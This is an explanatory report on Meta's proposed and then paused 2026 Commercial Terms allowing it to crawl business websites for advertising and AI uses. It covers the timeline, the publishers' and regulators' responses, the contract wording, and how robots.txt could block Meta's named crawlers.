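# Meta's paused commercial terms on scraping business websites for AI (October–November 2026)

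## What happened, and who was involved

On 5 November 2026 Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Threads, took down proposed changes to its Commercial Terms, the contract that governs business use of its products. Meta had planned to bring the changes into force on 20 November. They would have required businesses on those platforms to let Meta's automated software visit their websites and collect and reuse the content. News publishers feared that the reuse would include building AI products that compete with them for readers. Meta denied that the update was about news sites.

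Meta removed the web page where businesses could preview the terms and posted a notice in its Business Help Center. Tameez (2026) quoted the notice in full in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*. Meta wrote that the changes "are now paused and will not take effect on November 20, 2026". It gave no new date but promised a further update, and added that the terms in force before October 2026 remain in effect. A spokesperson said that Meta wanted to "take our time to get this right".

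Meta also paused changes to three companion documents: the Product Catalog Terms, the Self-Serve Ad Terms and the Ad Creative Generative AI Terms. Almost all the public argument has been about the Commercial Terms.

### Business accounts

Organisations use a Meta Business account to run pages, advertisements, messaging or shops on Meta's platforms. A bakery that answers customers on WhatsApp Business has one, and so does a newspaper that posts its stories to a Facebook Page (an organisation's public profile).

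The Commercial Terms apply to anyone who uses a Meta product "for business or commercial purposes", which Meta defines broadly. Heaton (2026) explains the definition for small firms in *Your Facebook page now comes with a licence to your website*. It covers buying advertisements, listing products for sale, developing an app and using Meta's measurement services. Managing a Page is enough by itself. The definition holds "regardless of the entity type", so on its face it covers a charity or a one-person local news site as well as a supermarket chain, and an organisation can fall under it without ever having paid Meta.

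This is why almost every news publisher has such an account. Publishers ordinarily use a Page to get their articles to readers on Facebook, and Meta counts any publisher with a Page as a business user. On 22 October, the News/Media Alliance, the industry's American trade body, wrote to Meta's chief executive that leaving would mean "forfeiting access to Meta's massive audience" (*An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg*, 2026). Digiday, a trade publication on media and marketing, reported that traffic from Facebook to publishers' sites had recovered slightly after two years in which Meta had distanced itself from distributing news. But publishers who had lost that traffic once were wary of counting on it again.

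### Crawling, scraping and training

Crawling means fetching web pages automatically. A program called a crawler requests a page much as a browser does, then follows its links from page to page, often returning later to look for changes. Search engines build their indexes this way. Scraping means copying content from the pages, such as the text of an article or the price of a pair of shoes. The two usually go together, because a company that wants to copy a whole site must first find all of its pages, but a crawler can also check that a page exists and keep almost nothing from it.

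Meta's proposed terms used several names for scraping software, including scrapers, bots, robots, spiders, crawlers and user agents. Most of these are loose synonyms, but "user agent" is the broadest because it covers any program that requests web pages on someone's behalf, including an ordinary browser.

Training is a separate step that does not always follow scraping. Training an AI model means using text, images or other data to adjust its parameters, the many numbers that determine what it produces. Suppose a language model is being trained on a news sentence that begins "The council voted to close the". The model assigns a probability to each word that might come next, such as "library", "school" or "road". The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the word the reporter actually wrote. Repeated over an enormous amount of text, these changes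 give the model its command of language and much of its knowledge of the world. The finished model can use what it learned without going back to the page.

A company can also use scraped material in an AI product without training a model on it. An assistant can fetch and summarise an article when a user asks, and an advertising system can copy a price from a shop's website into an advertisement, which need not involve a language model. The difference between training and other uses became important within a day of the first news reports, when Meta deleted the word "train" from its draft but left other uses in.

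*Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping*, an Associated Press report that Buchanan (2026) republished, reports that Meta can already train its models on the public posts of Facebook and Instagram users. The October proposal also covered businesses' own websites. For a newspaper, that meant its whole site, including articles it had never shared on Facebook.

### The parties

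Meta sells advertising across its platforms and develops AI, including an assistant called Meta AI. It has made paid deals with some publishers to use their journalism in AI, which Digiday read as a sign that the company was formalizing its access to news. Most of Meta's public statements in this dispute have come from Andy Stone, its vice president of communications. On 16 October Stone wrote on X that the update was meant to pull accurate information about products for sale on other companies' websites, for use in recommending ads and content, and was "not about scraping news sites". Meta has also maintained that its use of crawlers is not changing.

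The story began when Nieman Lab, a Harvard University site that covers the news business, found the terms. It asked three legal experts to review them and published the result on 15 October. The same day, Heer (2026), in *Meta's New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*, quoted the central finding that the terms, as written, could support an argument that Meta may scrape news sites and train its AI products on the content. That finding concerns what the wording would permit, while Stone's reply was about what Meta intended, so the two do not strictly contradict each other.

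Two trade bodies with similar names have led the publishers' response. The News Media Association represents national and regional news publishers in the United Kingdom. Its chief executive is Theo Bamber, who took over from Owen Meredith in April 2026. The News/Media Alliance is a separate American nonprofit with more than 2,000 newspaper, magazine and digital publishers as members. By its own count, they account for nearly 90 per cent of American daily newspaper circulation. Both bodies shorten their names to NMA, so a headline using those initials can refer to either. In a statement on 16 October, News/Media Alliance (2026) called the terms "outrageous and probably illegal", and six days later it wrote to Zuckerberg demanding that Meta withdraw them.

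The Movement for an Open Web is a campaign group that opposes the control of the web by a few large technology companies. According to the Associated Press, it made the original complaint to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator. When it announced its case, the CMA (2026) named both the group and the News Media Association among those who had raised concerns. The CMA is examining whether Meta has broken the law against the abuse of market power and has made no finding so far. Meta responded to the news of the case by saying it welcomed "the opportunity to explain our approach" (Stanciuc, 2026, *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers' content for AI*).

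### Timeline

All dates are in 2026.

- 15 October: Nieman Lab reports on the proposed terms, which Meta plans to bring into force on 30 October.
- 16 October: Meta deletes "train" from the list of uses and limits the rest to "advertising and business products".
- 23 October: Meta moves the start date from 30 October to 20 November.
- 28 October: Meta pledges to consult publishers before changing its terms; a Norwegian court grants a temporary injunction against them.
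- 30 October: The CMA opens its case.
- 4 November: The trade magazine Press Gazette publishes an interview in which Bamber accuses Meta of "holding news publishers over a barrel".
- 5 November: Meta takes down the preview of the terms and cancels the 20 November start.

On the afternoon of Friday 16 October, one day after Nieman Lab's report, Meta published a second draft of the terms that removed the word "train". *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again* (Heer, 2026) quoted Nieman Lab's follow-up, in which legal experts said that the new wording still allowed broad scraping of websites. By 21 October, politicians in the United Kingdom and publishers in Germany were asking regulators to stop the terms before they took effect.

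Regulators contributed to the postponement two days later. In *Meta delays business terms update over data scraping concerns*, Hutchinson (2026) cites Reuters in attributing the delay to questions from authorities in the European Union and the United Kingdom. The CMA similarly says that Meta announced the new date after "active engagement" with the regulator. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, confirmed that it had also discussed the terms with Meta, and it welcomed the delay.

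The three extra weeks did not satisfy critics. In late October, US Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, each wrote to Zuckerberg asking him to withdraw the terms. In Norway, 180 media companies asked a court to suspend the terms, and on 28 October it suspended them until it could fully assess their legality. A Brazilian court also issued a preliminary injunction before Meta took the terms down.

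Bamber was interviewed after these events and after Meta had promised to consult. In *Meta 'holding publishers over a barrel', says News Media Association chief* (Brooker, 2026), Bamber described publishers as "shocked and disgusted", said that Meta's delay was "not a solution", and wanted the British government to back the CMA in public. Meta removed the preview the next day.

### When the delay became indefinite

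News outlets disagree about when Meta postponed the terms indefinitely. Some say late October and others say 5 November, because Meta made two announcements and the first was ambiguous.

On 28 October Stone wrote on X that Meta did not plan to change its policies "without a full consultation with industry groups and leaders", and that the consultation "could extend beyond November 20, in which case we'd delay implementation". Taken literally, this was a firm promise to consult, but it promised a delay only if the consultation ran past 20 November. The terms could still have started on that date if the consultation had finished by then.

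Journalists and officials interpreted Meta's announcement differently. On the day of the announcement, 28 October, Bell (2026), in *Meta weighs delaying 'alarming' new business terms as backlash grows*, reported that Meta was considering a delay, while Reuters reported an indefinite delay. Five days later, Hutchinson (2026) also called the delay indefinite in the headline, *Meta delays commercial terms update indefinitely*, but wrote in the article only that it could become indefinite. The same article gives the original start date as 20 October, when it was 30 October. The CMA understood the announcement as a pause until Meta had consulted the industry. On 4 November, Brooker was still telling readers that publishers had until 20 November to decide whether to leave Meta's platforms.

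Sources differ by a day on when Meta made the pledge. Nieman Lab and the CMA both say 28 October, but according to the Associated Press report that Buchanan republished, Meta said on 29 October that it was listening to feedback and that its existing terms remained in place for now.

On 5 November, Meta stated without conditions that the changes would not take effect on 20 November. It gave no new date and removed the text that businesses would have had to accept. Tameez therefore dates the indefinite delay to that day, and Meta confirmed the delay in a statement to Nieman Lab. 5 November is the better date for the end of the deadline, because a publisher relying only on Stone's earlier post would have had to keep planning for 20 November.

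## What the proposed terms said and what they would have changed

The page that Meta took down on 5 November showed the second draft of its new Commercial Terms. Nearly all of the dispute was about one two-sentence paragraph. One sentence authorised Meta to send automated software to websites connected with its business users and copy what the software found there. The other covered what Meta could do with the copies. After a day of criticism, Meta rewrote the sentence about use but didn't change the one about access.

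*Meta's new terms let it crawl business websites to train AI* (Rijo, 2026) reproduces the whole paragraph from the first draft and compares it with the Commercial Terms in force. The most useful document for the second draft is the News/Media Alliance's 22 October letter to Zuckerberg, which quotes from both sentences of the reworded version. The table compares the two drafts with the existing terms, which include separate contracts for advertisers.

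| | Existing terms | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who allows crawling | Advertisers, under the advertising terms | Every business user | Every business user |
| Which sites | Advertisers' domains and URLs | Sites "associated with your products or services", and links "made available through your or users' use" of Meta's products | Same as first draft |
| Registration walls | No provision in the Commercial Terms | Meta may "create test credentials" | Same as first draft |
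| Repeat visits | No provision in the Commercial Terms | Meta may "periodically pull updates" | Same as first draft |
| What Meta may do with the content | Depends on the advertising contract | "provide, develop, improve, research, train and maintain the integrity of" Meta's products | "develop, improve, research, and maintain advertising and business products" |

### What the existing terms allow

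The Commercial Terms now in force are dated 6 March 2024. Meta edited them on 21 May 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, counted 46 modified sentences and classed all the changes as editorial, such as American spellings replacing British ones. The 2024 text is therefore a fair baseline for the October proposals.

Under that text, a business gives Meta a licence to the content it puts on Meta's platforms. The wording in ConductAtlas' *IP license grant for commercial content* covers photos, videos and other protected material that a business chooses to "share, post, or upload on or in connection with" Meta's products. Another ConductAtlas record shows that the licence also covers content that others, such as an advertising agency, post for the business.

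The licence applies only once someone posts something. A newspaper that posts a photograph to its Page licenses the photograph. If it posts a link, Meta gets the link and its preview, but this licence gives Meta no right to visit the newspaper's website and collect the rest of the article. Rijo found nothing in the 2024 terms resembling the crawling paragraph.

Advertisers are in a different position because they have also accepted contracts that do provide for crawling. *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30* (Kubicki, 2026) summarises a comparison by Search Engine Journal, a search marketing trade site. According to that summary, the Self-Serve Ad Terms of 22 August 2025 let Meta crawl advertisers' domains and URLs. These terms govern ads that businesses buy through Meta's own online tools.

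Meta's 2024 Ad Creative Generative AI Terms apply to businesses that use its AI tools to make ads. Mean CEO's *Meta's New Business Terms Let It Crawl Your Website and Train AI*, a guide for start-up founders, reports that these terms allow Meta to crawl the web addresses an advertiser supplies with its ads. Meta may use the results only "in connection with your ads", and the terms do not mention training.

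Southern (2026) wrote in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* on 10 November that the advertising terms still in force let Meta crawl advertisers' sites, "including for training". If so, some businesses had given Meta the right to train AI on their sites before anyone noticed the October proposals, and the pause did not remove that right.

That training right is most likely in the Self-Serve Ad Terms, since Mean CEO found no training permission in the Ad Creative Generative AI Terms. Southern's earlier comparison also suggests this. *Meta's New Terms Expand Crawling Rights Beyond Advertisers* (Southern, 2026) describes the new Commercial Terms as widening rights that ad buyers "had already granted". But Kubicki's summary of the Self-Serve Ad Terms mentions crawling but not training, so Southern is the only source reporting a training right.

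Whatever their exact wording, the advertising terms bind only advertisers, such as a newspaper that buys Facebook ads to promote its subscriptions, and not a charity or newspaper that runs a Page without buying ads. In its letter, the News/Media Alliance treats advertising on Meta as an ordinary part of a publisher's business, so many of its members have probably accepted these terms already.

### Which websites Meta could visit

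The sentence on access extended this permission from advertisers to everyone with a business account. It authorised Meta, "or any entity acting on our behalf", to use automated software to "access, index, cache, analyse, collect, retrieve or crawl" websites, so contractors could do the work for Meta. Several of these verbs cover more than visiting a page. Indexing a site means building a searchable list of what its pages contain, and caching a page means storing a copy of it.

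The terms would have let Meta do this to any site "associated with your products or services" and "any content available through" it. The draft did not define "associated with". Rijo suggests that for a shop, the phrase might cover only the pages that describe goods for sale. It could cover a newspaper's entire site, because a newspaper's product is its journalism.

The clause could also have covered content outside a business's own website. Stephen Beale, founder and editor of The Steampunk Explorer, asked a lawyer about it because many of the site's readers sell creative work online. According to Mean CEO, the lawyer told Beale that "any content", read broadly, could include e-books, videos and music on platforms such as Amazon or Bandcamp. On that reading, a novelist with a Facebook Page might have authorised Meta to collect their novel as well as the page advertising it. The lawyer added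 that a narrower reading was possible. The draft did not define the phrase, so it was unclear which reading applied.

Even on the narrower reading, an ordinary firm could expose more than it realised. Heaton, writing for small businesses, listed old pages, forgotten PDFs and staff profiles among the material the terms could cover, and advised firms to check for content that belongs to others, such as stock photographs or a partner's material. Newspapers publish a lot of such content, including agency pictures and syndicated columns, and the draft made no exception for it.

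A separate phrase covered web addresses "made available through your or users' use" of Meta's products, not only addresses on the business's own sites. If a reader posted a link to an article on Facebook, the phrase would have covered that address, whoever owned the article. The News/Media Alliance read the clause as covering every article on a publisher's website "or that a reader shares".

It is hard to see how that could work as a contract, because a business cannot give Meta permission to copy someone else's website. Rijo notes that the draft did not explain how a business could do so. A court might avoid this problem by applying the phrase only to pages owned by Meta's business users, but the draft contained no such limit, and a publisher reading it in October could not assume one.

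The permission would also have been ongoing, because the terms let Meta "periodically pull updates" from the sites. Shops need such updates to keep the prices in their advertisements current. But if a newspaper had accepted the terms in October, its permission would also have covered articles its reporters had not yet written.

### Test credentials and paywalls

The draft let Meta "create test credentials", meaning usernames and passwords for accounts that Meta would open on a business's site, to reach content visible only to people who log in. James Grimmelmann, a professor of digital and information law at Cornell Law School, was one of three experts who reviewed the first draft for Nieman Lab. He said the wording would technically let Meta "sign up as a fake user" to get behind a registration wall, a page that asks readers to open a free account before they can continue.

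Such accounts have ordinary commercial uses. A wholesaler may show prices only to registered customers, so a program that checks those prices has to log in. But the draft did not restrict test credentials to shops or to checking prices. Heaton warned that the credentials would give access to customer portals, member areas and downloads behind a free login.

Nieman Lab asked Meta whether the credentials would also get past paywalls. Meta declined to answer, which left publishers with only the draft's wording to judge by. A strict paywall would still stop a program that had only a free account. Many news sites, however, let each registered reader see a few articles a month before asking for money, and a program that could create accounts at will could open another whenever it reached the limit. Nothing suggests that Meta planned to do this, but the draft did not rule it out.

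### What Meta could do with the content

The first draft allowed Meta to use "any content" from the sites to "provide, develop, improve, research, train and maintain the integrity of" its products. Publishers paid most attention to "train", but some of the other verbs were just as broad. Using content to "provide" a product could mean showing it to users, for example in an AI assistant's answer. Maintaining a product's integrity probably means work such as detecting scams, which few publishers would object to.

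Grimmelmann told Nieman Lab that, for news publishers, the sentence "clearly represents permission to Meta to train AI" on anything from their sites. He said it might also let Meta deploy some of the content "even in competition with the publishers themselves". These remarks appear in Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026), which collected the early reporting.

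The permission's scope depended on what counted as a Meta product. The draft used the phrase "Meta Company Products", and Nieman Lab reported that Meta's terms of service include "AI at Meta" among them. According to the News/Media Alliance, the definition covers all of Meta's websites, products and apps, including those not yet launched. The letter names the Meta AI assistant, an AI agent called Muse and a set of tools called Business Agents.

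The sentence's grammar also allows a narrower reading. It ended by mentioning "services and features provided under these Commercial Terms", along with any supplemental terms that applied. If the words from "provided" onward qualified everything before them, Meta could use the content only for products it supplies to businesses. If they qualified only "services and features", Meta could use it for any of its products. The three experts took the broader reading, but Meta later said that the crawling terms had only ever applied to its ads and business products, which fits the narrower one.

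The first draft also changed the rules for content that businesses post to Meta's platforms. The existing terms require a business to hold the rights Meta needs to "display, distribute and deliver" its posts. The draft added the right to "create derivative works", which are works based on an existing one, such as translations or adaptations. Rijo found another new sentence that let Meta use posted content to "provide, develop, improve, research and maintain" Meta Company Products. That list did not include "train", although the list for scraped content a few lines away did.

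Permission to train would have been valuable to Meta because the law on training without permission is unsettled. In American copyright law, the fair use doctrine allows some copying without the owner's consent, and AI companies rely on it when authors and publishers sue them. Meta won one such case in 2025, but others continue. Heer suggested that the new terms were a way to protect Meta from the mixed results that fair use arguments have had in US courts. A company that can show a licence does not have to prove fair use. But the experts who spoke to Nieman Lab said that the legality of training on the content would still depend on fair use, and it certainly would if a court refused to enforce the clause.

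The News/Media Alliance complained that Meta had not confirmed whether the new terms would supersede publishers' existing paid AI deals. If they did, a publisher that had sold Meta a licence for some of its journalism might have given it a broader one for free through its Facebook Page.

### The rewording of 16 October

Sources disagree about when Meta changed the sentence on use, and about whether it deleted or rewrote it. Bot Mutiny, following The Verge, says that Meta removed the sentence on Saturday 17 October. Friday 16 October is better supported. Nieman Lab, which was following the terms closely, gave that date and the time of day in the passage that Heer quoted, and Tameez repeated the date in November.

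Meta replaced the sentence that The Verge identified with a narrower one. Six days later, the News/Media Alliance quoted the replacement, which let Meta use the content to "develop, improve, research, and maintain advertising and business products". *Meta updates Terms of Service amid concerns around data scraping* (Hutchinson, 2026) also described a change of wording. Meta had therefore kept some permission to use scraped content.

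The sentence on access stayed the same. The News/Media Alliance's letter quotes the same verbs, the same phrases about associated sites and shared links, and the same mention of test credentials. On 26 October, Southern (2026) confirmed in *Meta Delays The Terms That Let It Crawl Business Sites* that the permission to crawl business users' sites had not changed.

The effect of the rewording depends partly on whether "develop" and "improve" include training. In ordinary speech they do, because training is how a company develops an AI model. Meta could argue that they don't, because the first draft listed "train" separately, which suggests that the word covered something the other two did not and that deleting it narrowed the permission. But deleting a permission is weaker than adding a prohibition, and neither Nieman Lab nor the News/Media Alliance reported any new wording that forbade training.

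The limit to "advertising and business products" was, on its face, a more substantial change, because Meta AI, as a consumer assistant, would not obviously qualify. But the draft did not define the phrase. Almost all of Meta's products carry advertising or could, and an AI agent that Meta supplies to shops is plainly a business product. Grimmelmann told Nieman Lab that the permission to develop such products was "still broad enough to drive a truck through".

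Meta may have meant the second draft to cover only the work of one crawler, meta-externalads. Its public documentation gives that crawler's purpose as "improving advertising and other business-related products and services", which is close to the draft's phrase. But the draft named no crawler, so it would not have limited Meta to that one. The News/Media Alliance objected that Meta had not promised to confine its scraping to identified bots, and asked for talks on exactly which products and uses Meta had in mind.

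The narrower limit may also have applied only to scraped content. In its letter, the News/Media Alliance separately quotes a permission to use publishers' content to "provide, develop, improve, research, and maintain Meta Company Products". Those words match the sentence Rijo found about posts on Meta's own platforms. Meta seems to have narrowed what it could do with a newspaper's website but kept the broader permission for what the newspaper posted on Facebook.

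### One newspaper under each text

The Harwick Courier, a weekly newspaper invented for this example, has a Facebook Page for posting links and photographs, and an advertising account for promoting subscriptions. Anyone can read the headlines and opening paragraphs on its website. Visitors must register for a free account to read full articles, and only paying subscribers can read the archive.

Suppose the Courier publishes a long report on the closure of the town library and posts a photograph and a short summary to its Page. The existing Commercial Terms give Meta a licence to the photograph and the summary, but no right to collect the report from the Courier's website.

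But because the Courier buys ads, the Self-Serve Ad Terms let Meta crawl its domain, which includes both the library report and the subscription offer. If Southern is right, Meta may also train on what it collects. Kubicki's description of those terms mentions no right to create accounts, so the full text of the report probably stays behind the registration wall. A rival paper with a Page but no advertising account would have granted none of these permissions. Meta could still crawl the rival's public pages, as any company can, but it could not say that the rival had agreed.

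Under the first draft, both papers would have authorised Meta to crawl their sites. At the Courier, Meta could have opened a test account, read the library report in full and returned each week for the new edition. It could also have collected the site's agency photographs and readers' comments. Meta declined to say whether it could have entered the archive. If a reader had posted a link to the council's document about the library, the wording would have covered that page too, although neither the reader nor the Courier could license it.

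Meta could then have used the report to train the model behind Meta AI. It could also have given the report's main points to a Harwick resident who asked the assistant why the library was closing. The resident would not have needed to visit the Courier, which would have lost a reader and perhaps a registration.

The second draft would have let Meta fetch the same material but changed how Meta could use it. Meta would have found it harder to justify using the report to answer the resident's question, because a general assistant is not obviously an advertising or business product. It could more easily have justified using the Courier's reporting to build a tool that writes advertisements for local shops, which are the Courier's own advertisers. If the same AI model served both the tool and the assistant, any improvement made for the tool would also have reached the assistant.

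### Did anything change?

Meta maintained throughout that the update changed nothing of substance. A spokesperson told Nieman Lab that the new version gathered language about crawling that had been scattered across several sets of terms, including those for generative AI in advertising. Stone said Meta wanted product information for ads and recommendations. Stone and another spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, also said there was "no change to how Meta uses web crawlers". After the rewording, Roberts told The Verge that the crawling terms "only applied to our ads and business products" and that Meta had clarified this in the text.

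The stated purpose is believable, since access to whole domains and repeat visits would help Meta keep the prices and stock levels in advertisements up to date. But the clause covered "any content", and Meta could have written "product information" if that was all it wanted.

The claim that Meta was gathering scattered clauses is partly true, since the existing advertising terms do provide for crawling, but it does not explain how the crawling paragraph came to be in the Commercial Terms. Meta said the reorganisation was meant to "reduce overlap between our agreements", according to Mean CEO, which relies on Beale. Meta was folding the Ad Creative Generative AI Terms into the Self-Serve Ad Terms, so the crawling permission in the Ad Creative terms would have moved from one advertising contract to another. The document Meta was folding into the Commercial Terms was the Product Catalog Terms,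 in which Beale found no mention of crawling.

Beale had noticed the crawling clause before Nieman Lab's report. On 2 October a notice about the update appeared in Meta Business Suite, the dashboard for business accounts. Beale compared the old and new terms, and the crawling paragraph "immediately jumped out". Beale published the clause on 14 October and asked Meta to show where the language had appeared before. A spokesperson replied that the update only consolidated existing terms. Beale sent three emails and was still waiting for an example when Mean CEO wrote its account.

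Meta might have taken the paragraph from the Self-Serve Ad Terms, but putting it in the Commercial Terms would have extended it from advertisers to every organisation with a Page. Kubicki adds that Meta was introducing the same wider permission in the advertising terms at the same time, so advertisers too would have agreed to more than before.

The News/Media Alliance called the new language "a clear change over the prior terms". That is correct for publishers that do not advertise on Meta, since they would have gone from granting no crawling permission to granting a very broad one. Publishers that do advertise had already agreed to some crawling and, according to Southern, to training, so the change for them was smaller than the letter implies. The main additions for them would have been the test credentials and the extension to other people's links.

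Meta's statement about its crawlers, by contrast, may well be accurate. Its documentation already described a crawler called meta-externalagent, whose purposes include "training foundation AI models". Mean CEO put Meta's share of all traffic from AI and search crawlers at 7.5 per cent in July 2025. Meta was collecting web content for AI long before it proposed the new terms, and it could have continued in the same way afterwards.

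But even if the crawling had stayed the same, its legal basis would have changed. Before, Meta copied what websites left open to it and defended the copying in court if it had to. Under the proposed terms, it could have answered a publisher's complaint by pointing to the publisher's agreement, whether or not the publisher had tried to block Meta's crawlers with robots.txt. Benjamin Sobel, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, likened the arrangement to tying in antitrust law and said that anyone who wanted Meta's business products would have to "also acquiesce to the scraping and crawling permissions".

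Matt Topic, a media and intellectual property lawyer at Loevy & Loevy, called the paragraph "a remarkable provision to bury" in terms of service. He was unsure whether a court would enforce it but thought that "publishers should assume that it would be enforceable". A publisher following that advice had to plan around what the contract permitted, because Stone's assurance that the update was not about news sites appeared only on X. The News/Media Alliance argued that if Meta meant its public statements, it should not object to writing the same commitments into the terms.

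## Whether robots.txt could have kept Meta out

According to Mean CEO, Meta told Nieman Lab that website owners could still control access with robots.txt. This is a text file in which a site asks crawlers to leave some or all of its pages alone. How well it would have protected a newspaper that distrusted the proposed terms depends on what the file can do against any crawler and on what Meta had committed to do about its own.

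### A request, not a lock

Martijn Koster devised robots.txt in 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, later published a formal specification, *RFC 9309*. *RFC 9309* describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and adds that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". A crawler that ignores the file can still load the pages.

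The file is always located at the site's domain followed by /robots.txt, and it consists of groups of lines. Each group names one or more crawlers on "user-agent" lines, then uses "allow" and "disallow" lines to list the parts of the site they may or may not visit. A crawler looks for the group with its own name. If there isn't one, it follows the group marked with an asterisk, which stands for all other crawlers. If that is missing too, no rules apply. When an "allow" line and a "disallow" line both match a page, the longer, more specific one applies.

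Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler that has downloaded the file "MUST" follow the rules it can read. But the IETF cannot make a company adopt the standard. Operators also choose their crawlers' names, so a site owner cannot write a rule that names a crawler if its operator has not disclosed the name.

Unlike robots.txt, a paywall withholds the article on the newspaper's own server until a subscriber logs in. A firewall also works on the publisher's side, refusing requests from particular programs or network addresses. To block Meta this way, a publisher has to recognise its traffic, but Meta publishes no downloadable list of its crawlers' addresses, according to PPC Land, a trade site on digital marketing. Site operators have to look up whether an address belongs to Meta's network, which is hard for small publishers without tools for analysing their server logs. Koster and colleagues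 recommend real access controls, such as passwords, for anything private, and warn that listing a private page in robots.txt reveals its address to everyone.

A contractual ban is a clause in a website's terms of use that forbids scraping. It may give the publisher a legal claim against a company that agreed to it, but it doesn't physically stop a crawler. Meta has tried to limit such claims in the Platform Terms, the existing contract for its developer tools, by rejecting any terms attached to a developer's app or content, "even if we click or tap agreement". If a newspaper used those tools, Meta might argue that it wasn't bound by the newspaper's terms even if it accepted them while opening a test account. But the clause covers only dealings "in connection with Platform", so it might not apply to a crawler's visit to an ordinary web page.

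### Meta's five crawlers

In its developer documentation, Meta names five crawlers and explains how to block them.

| Crawler | What it collects, and why | Position on robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| facebookexternalhit | Titles, descriptions and thumbnail images from pages that people share on Meta's apps, for link previews | May bypass the file for security or integrity checks, such as looking for malware |
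| meta-webindexer | Online content, to improve search results in Meta AI | No exception listed, but no express promise |
| meta-externalads | Web content, for uses "such as improving advertising and other business-related products and services" | No exception listed, but no express promise |
| meta-externalagent | Web content, for uses such as training foundation AI models or improving products by indexing content | No exception listed, but no express promise |
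| meta-externalfetcher | Individual links that a user asks for; also helps Meta evaluate and improve AI agents | May bypass the file |

Meta tells website owners that "in order to block these crawlers" they should add a disallow rule for each one. It then lists exceptions for only two, which suggests that the other three obey such rules. PPC Land reads the page this way and describes meta-externalagent as a crawler "expected to honour exclusion rules". That expectation is reasonable, but Meta's wording stops short of a commitment, since it describes robots.txt as a way for owners to specify how they "would prefer" its crawlers to behave.

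The list may also be incomplete, since Meta says it covers only its "most common" crawlers. Meta introduces the stated purposes with "such as", so it has not ruled out other uses of what each crawler collects.

Meta can also change the page at any time. Fortune (2024) reported that Meta disclosed its new AI crawler in late July 2024 by updating the developer site, without a public announcement. A spokesperson said Meta had run a crawler under another name, Facebook External Hit, "for years" and had used it "for different purposes over time". Before that July, a publisher that wanted to refuse AI training but keep its link previews had no separate crawler name to block.

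### A sample file

The Harwick Courier, the invented newspaper from the previous section, wants to keep its reporting out of Meta's AI products without losing its link previews or its subscription ads. Its robots.txt could read:

```
User-agent: meta-externalagent
User-agent: meta-webindexer
User-agent: meta-externalfetcher
Disallow: /

User-agent: facebookexternalhit
User-agent: meta-externalads
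Allow: /
```

The single slash after "Disallow" matches every page on the site. The first group in the file names meta-externalagent, so that crawler will collect nothing if it complies. Meta warns that changes can take up to 24 hours to take effect because its crawlers may keep an old copy of the file. The change does not remove articles that Meta has already collected.

The same rule stops meta-webindexer. Meta says that allowing this crawler helps it cite and link to a site in Meta AI's answers, so by blocking it the Courier may lose some readers who would have followed those links.

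The robots.txt rule for meta-externalfetcher may have no effect. If a Harwick resident gives Meta AI a link to the Courier's report on the library closure and asks for a summary, Meta reserves the right to fetch the page despite the rule. The registration wall would still hide most of the report, unless Meta used an account to get past it.

The two crawlers in the second group can visit every public page. When someone shares a Courier article on Facebook, facebookexternalhit supplies the headline and picture. With meta-externalads, Meta can read the subscription offer that the Courier advertises, and also all the public journalism around it.

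The Courier's robots.txt has no group for other crawlers, so a contractor using a name not listed there could collect everything. This gap mattered in October because both drafts extended the permission to "any entity acting on our behalf". The Courier could add an asterisk group that disallows the whole site, but it would then have to list every crawler it still wanted to allow, including search engines' crawlers.

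A publisher can allow meta-webindexer, which serves Meta AI's search results, and disallow meta-externalagent, which Meta uses for both training and product indexing. A publisher that wants the indexing done by meta-externalagent has to accept training as well. PPC Land criticises Meta for using one name for both purposes, but it goes too far in arguing that a publisher therefore cannot appear in Meta AI's answers while refusing training.

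### Would the terms have overridden the file?

Meta's argument is somewhat persuasive. The crawling paragraph gave Meta permission to visit websites but did not forbid their owners from blocking its crawlers, and Meta said the terms did not change how it used those crawlers. If that was true, a robots.txt file that kept meta-externalagent out in September would still have kept it out in December.

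The News/Media Alliance replied in its October letter that Meta's terms "do not confirm that it will abide by the restrictions". It asked Meta to discuss how it would respect robots.txt files, registration walls and paywalls. Norwegian publishers went further and demanded that Meta promise in the new terms to respect publishers' reservations against scraping, according to the Associated Press.

In the passage that Heer quoted, legal experts also told Nieman Lab that the second draft could supersede robots.txt files. If the Courier had accepted the terms while its file disallowed meta-externalagent, and had then sued Meta for crawling the site, it would have cited the file. Meta would have cited the contract, in which the Courier authorised the crawling. The contract looks stronger, since the robots.txt standard itself treats the file as only a request.

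The Courier could answer that Meta had publicly told site owners to use robots.txt to control its crawlers, so Meta could hardly claim that the Courier's file meant nothing. A court might read the general permission in the terms as subject to the specific refusal in the file. But a publisher could not know that in advance, and one sentence in the terms would have removed the doubt. The uncertainty matters especially in the EU, where publishers can use machine-readable notices to reserve their rights under copyright law.

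Meta could still add that sentence. On 18 November it announced a three-stage consultation on the paused terms, according to the Japanese news report *メタ、商用利用規約の改定を保留したまま報道機関と協議 改定案は2027年初めに提示* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Publishers had raised concerns about how the terms would apply to Meta's crawlers. Meta expects to show publishers and regulators a revised draft in early 2027.

### The cost of blocking the ads crawler

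Even if Meta obeyed every robots.txt file, some publishers might be unable to block all of its crawlers. The News/Media Alliance told Zuckerberg that publishers "generally must allow Meta's ads crawler for their advertising to function". It added that the terms did not limit how Meta could use content from that crawler. A newspaper that let the crawler in to check an advertisement might therefore also have supplied articles for other products, although the second draft limited these to advertising and business products.

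This objection is the most practical because it applies even if Meta keeps its word about robots.txt, but there is little documentation to support it. The letter gives no example of a campaign that failed because a publisher had blocked the crawler, and Meta does not explain in its crawler documentation how blocking affects an advertiser.

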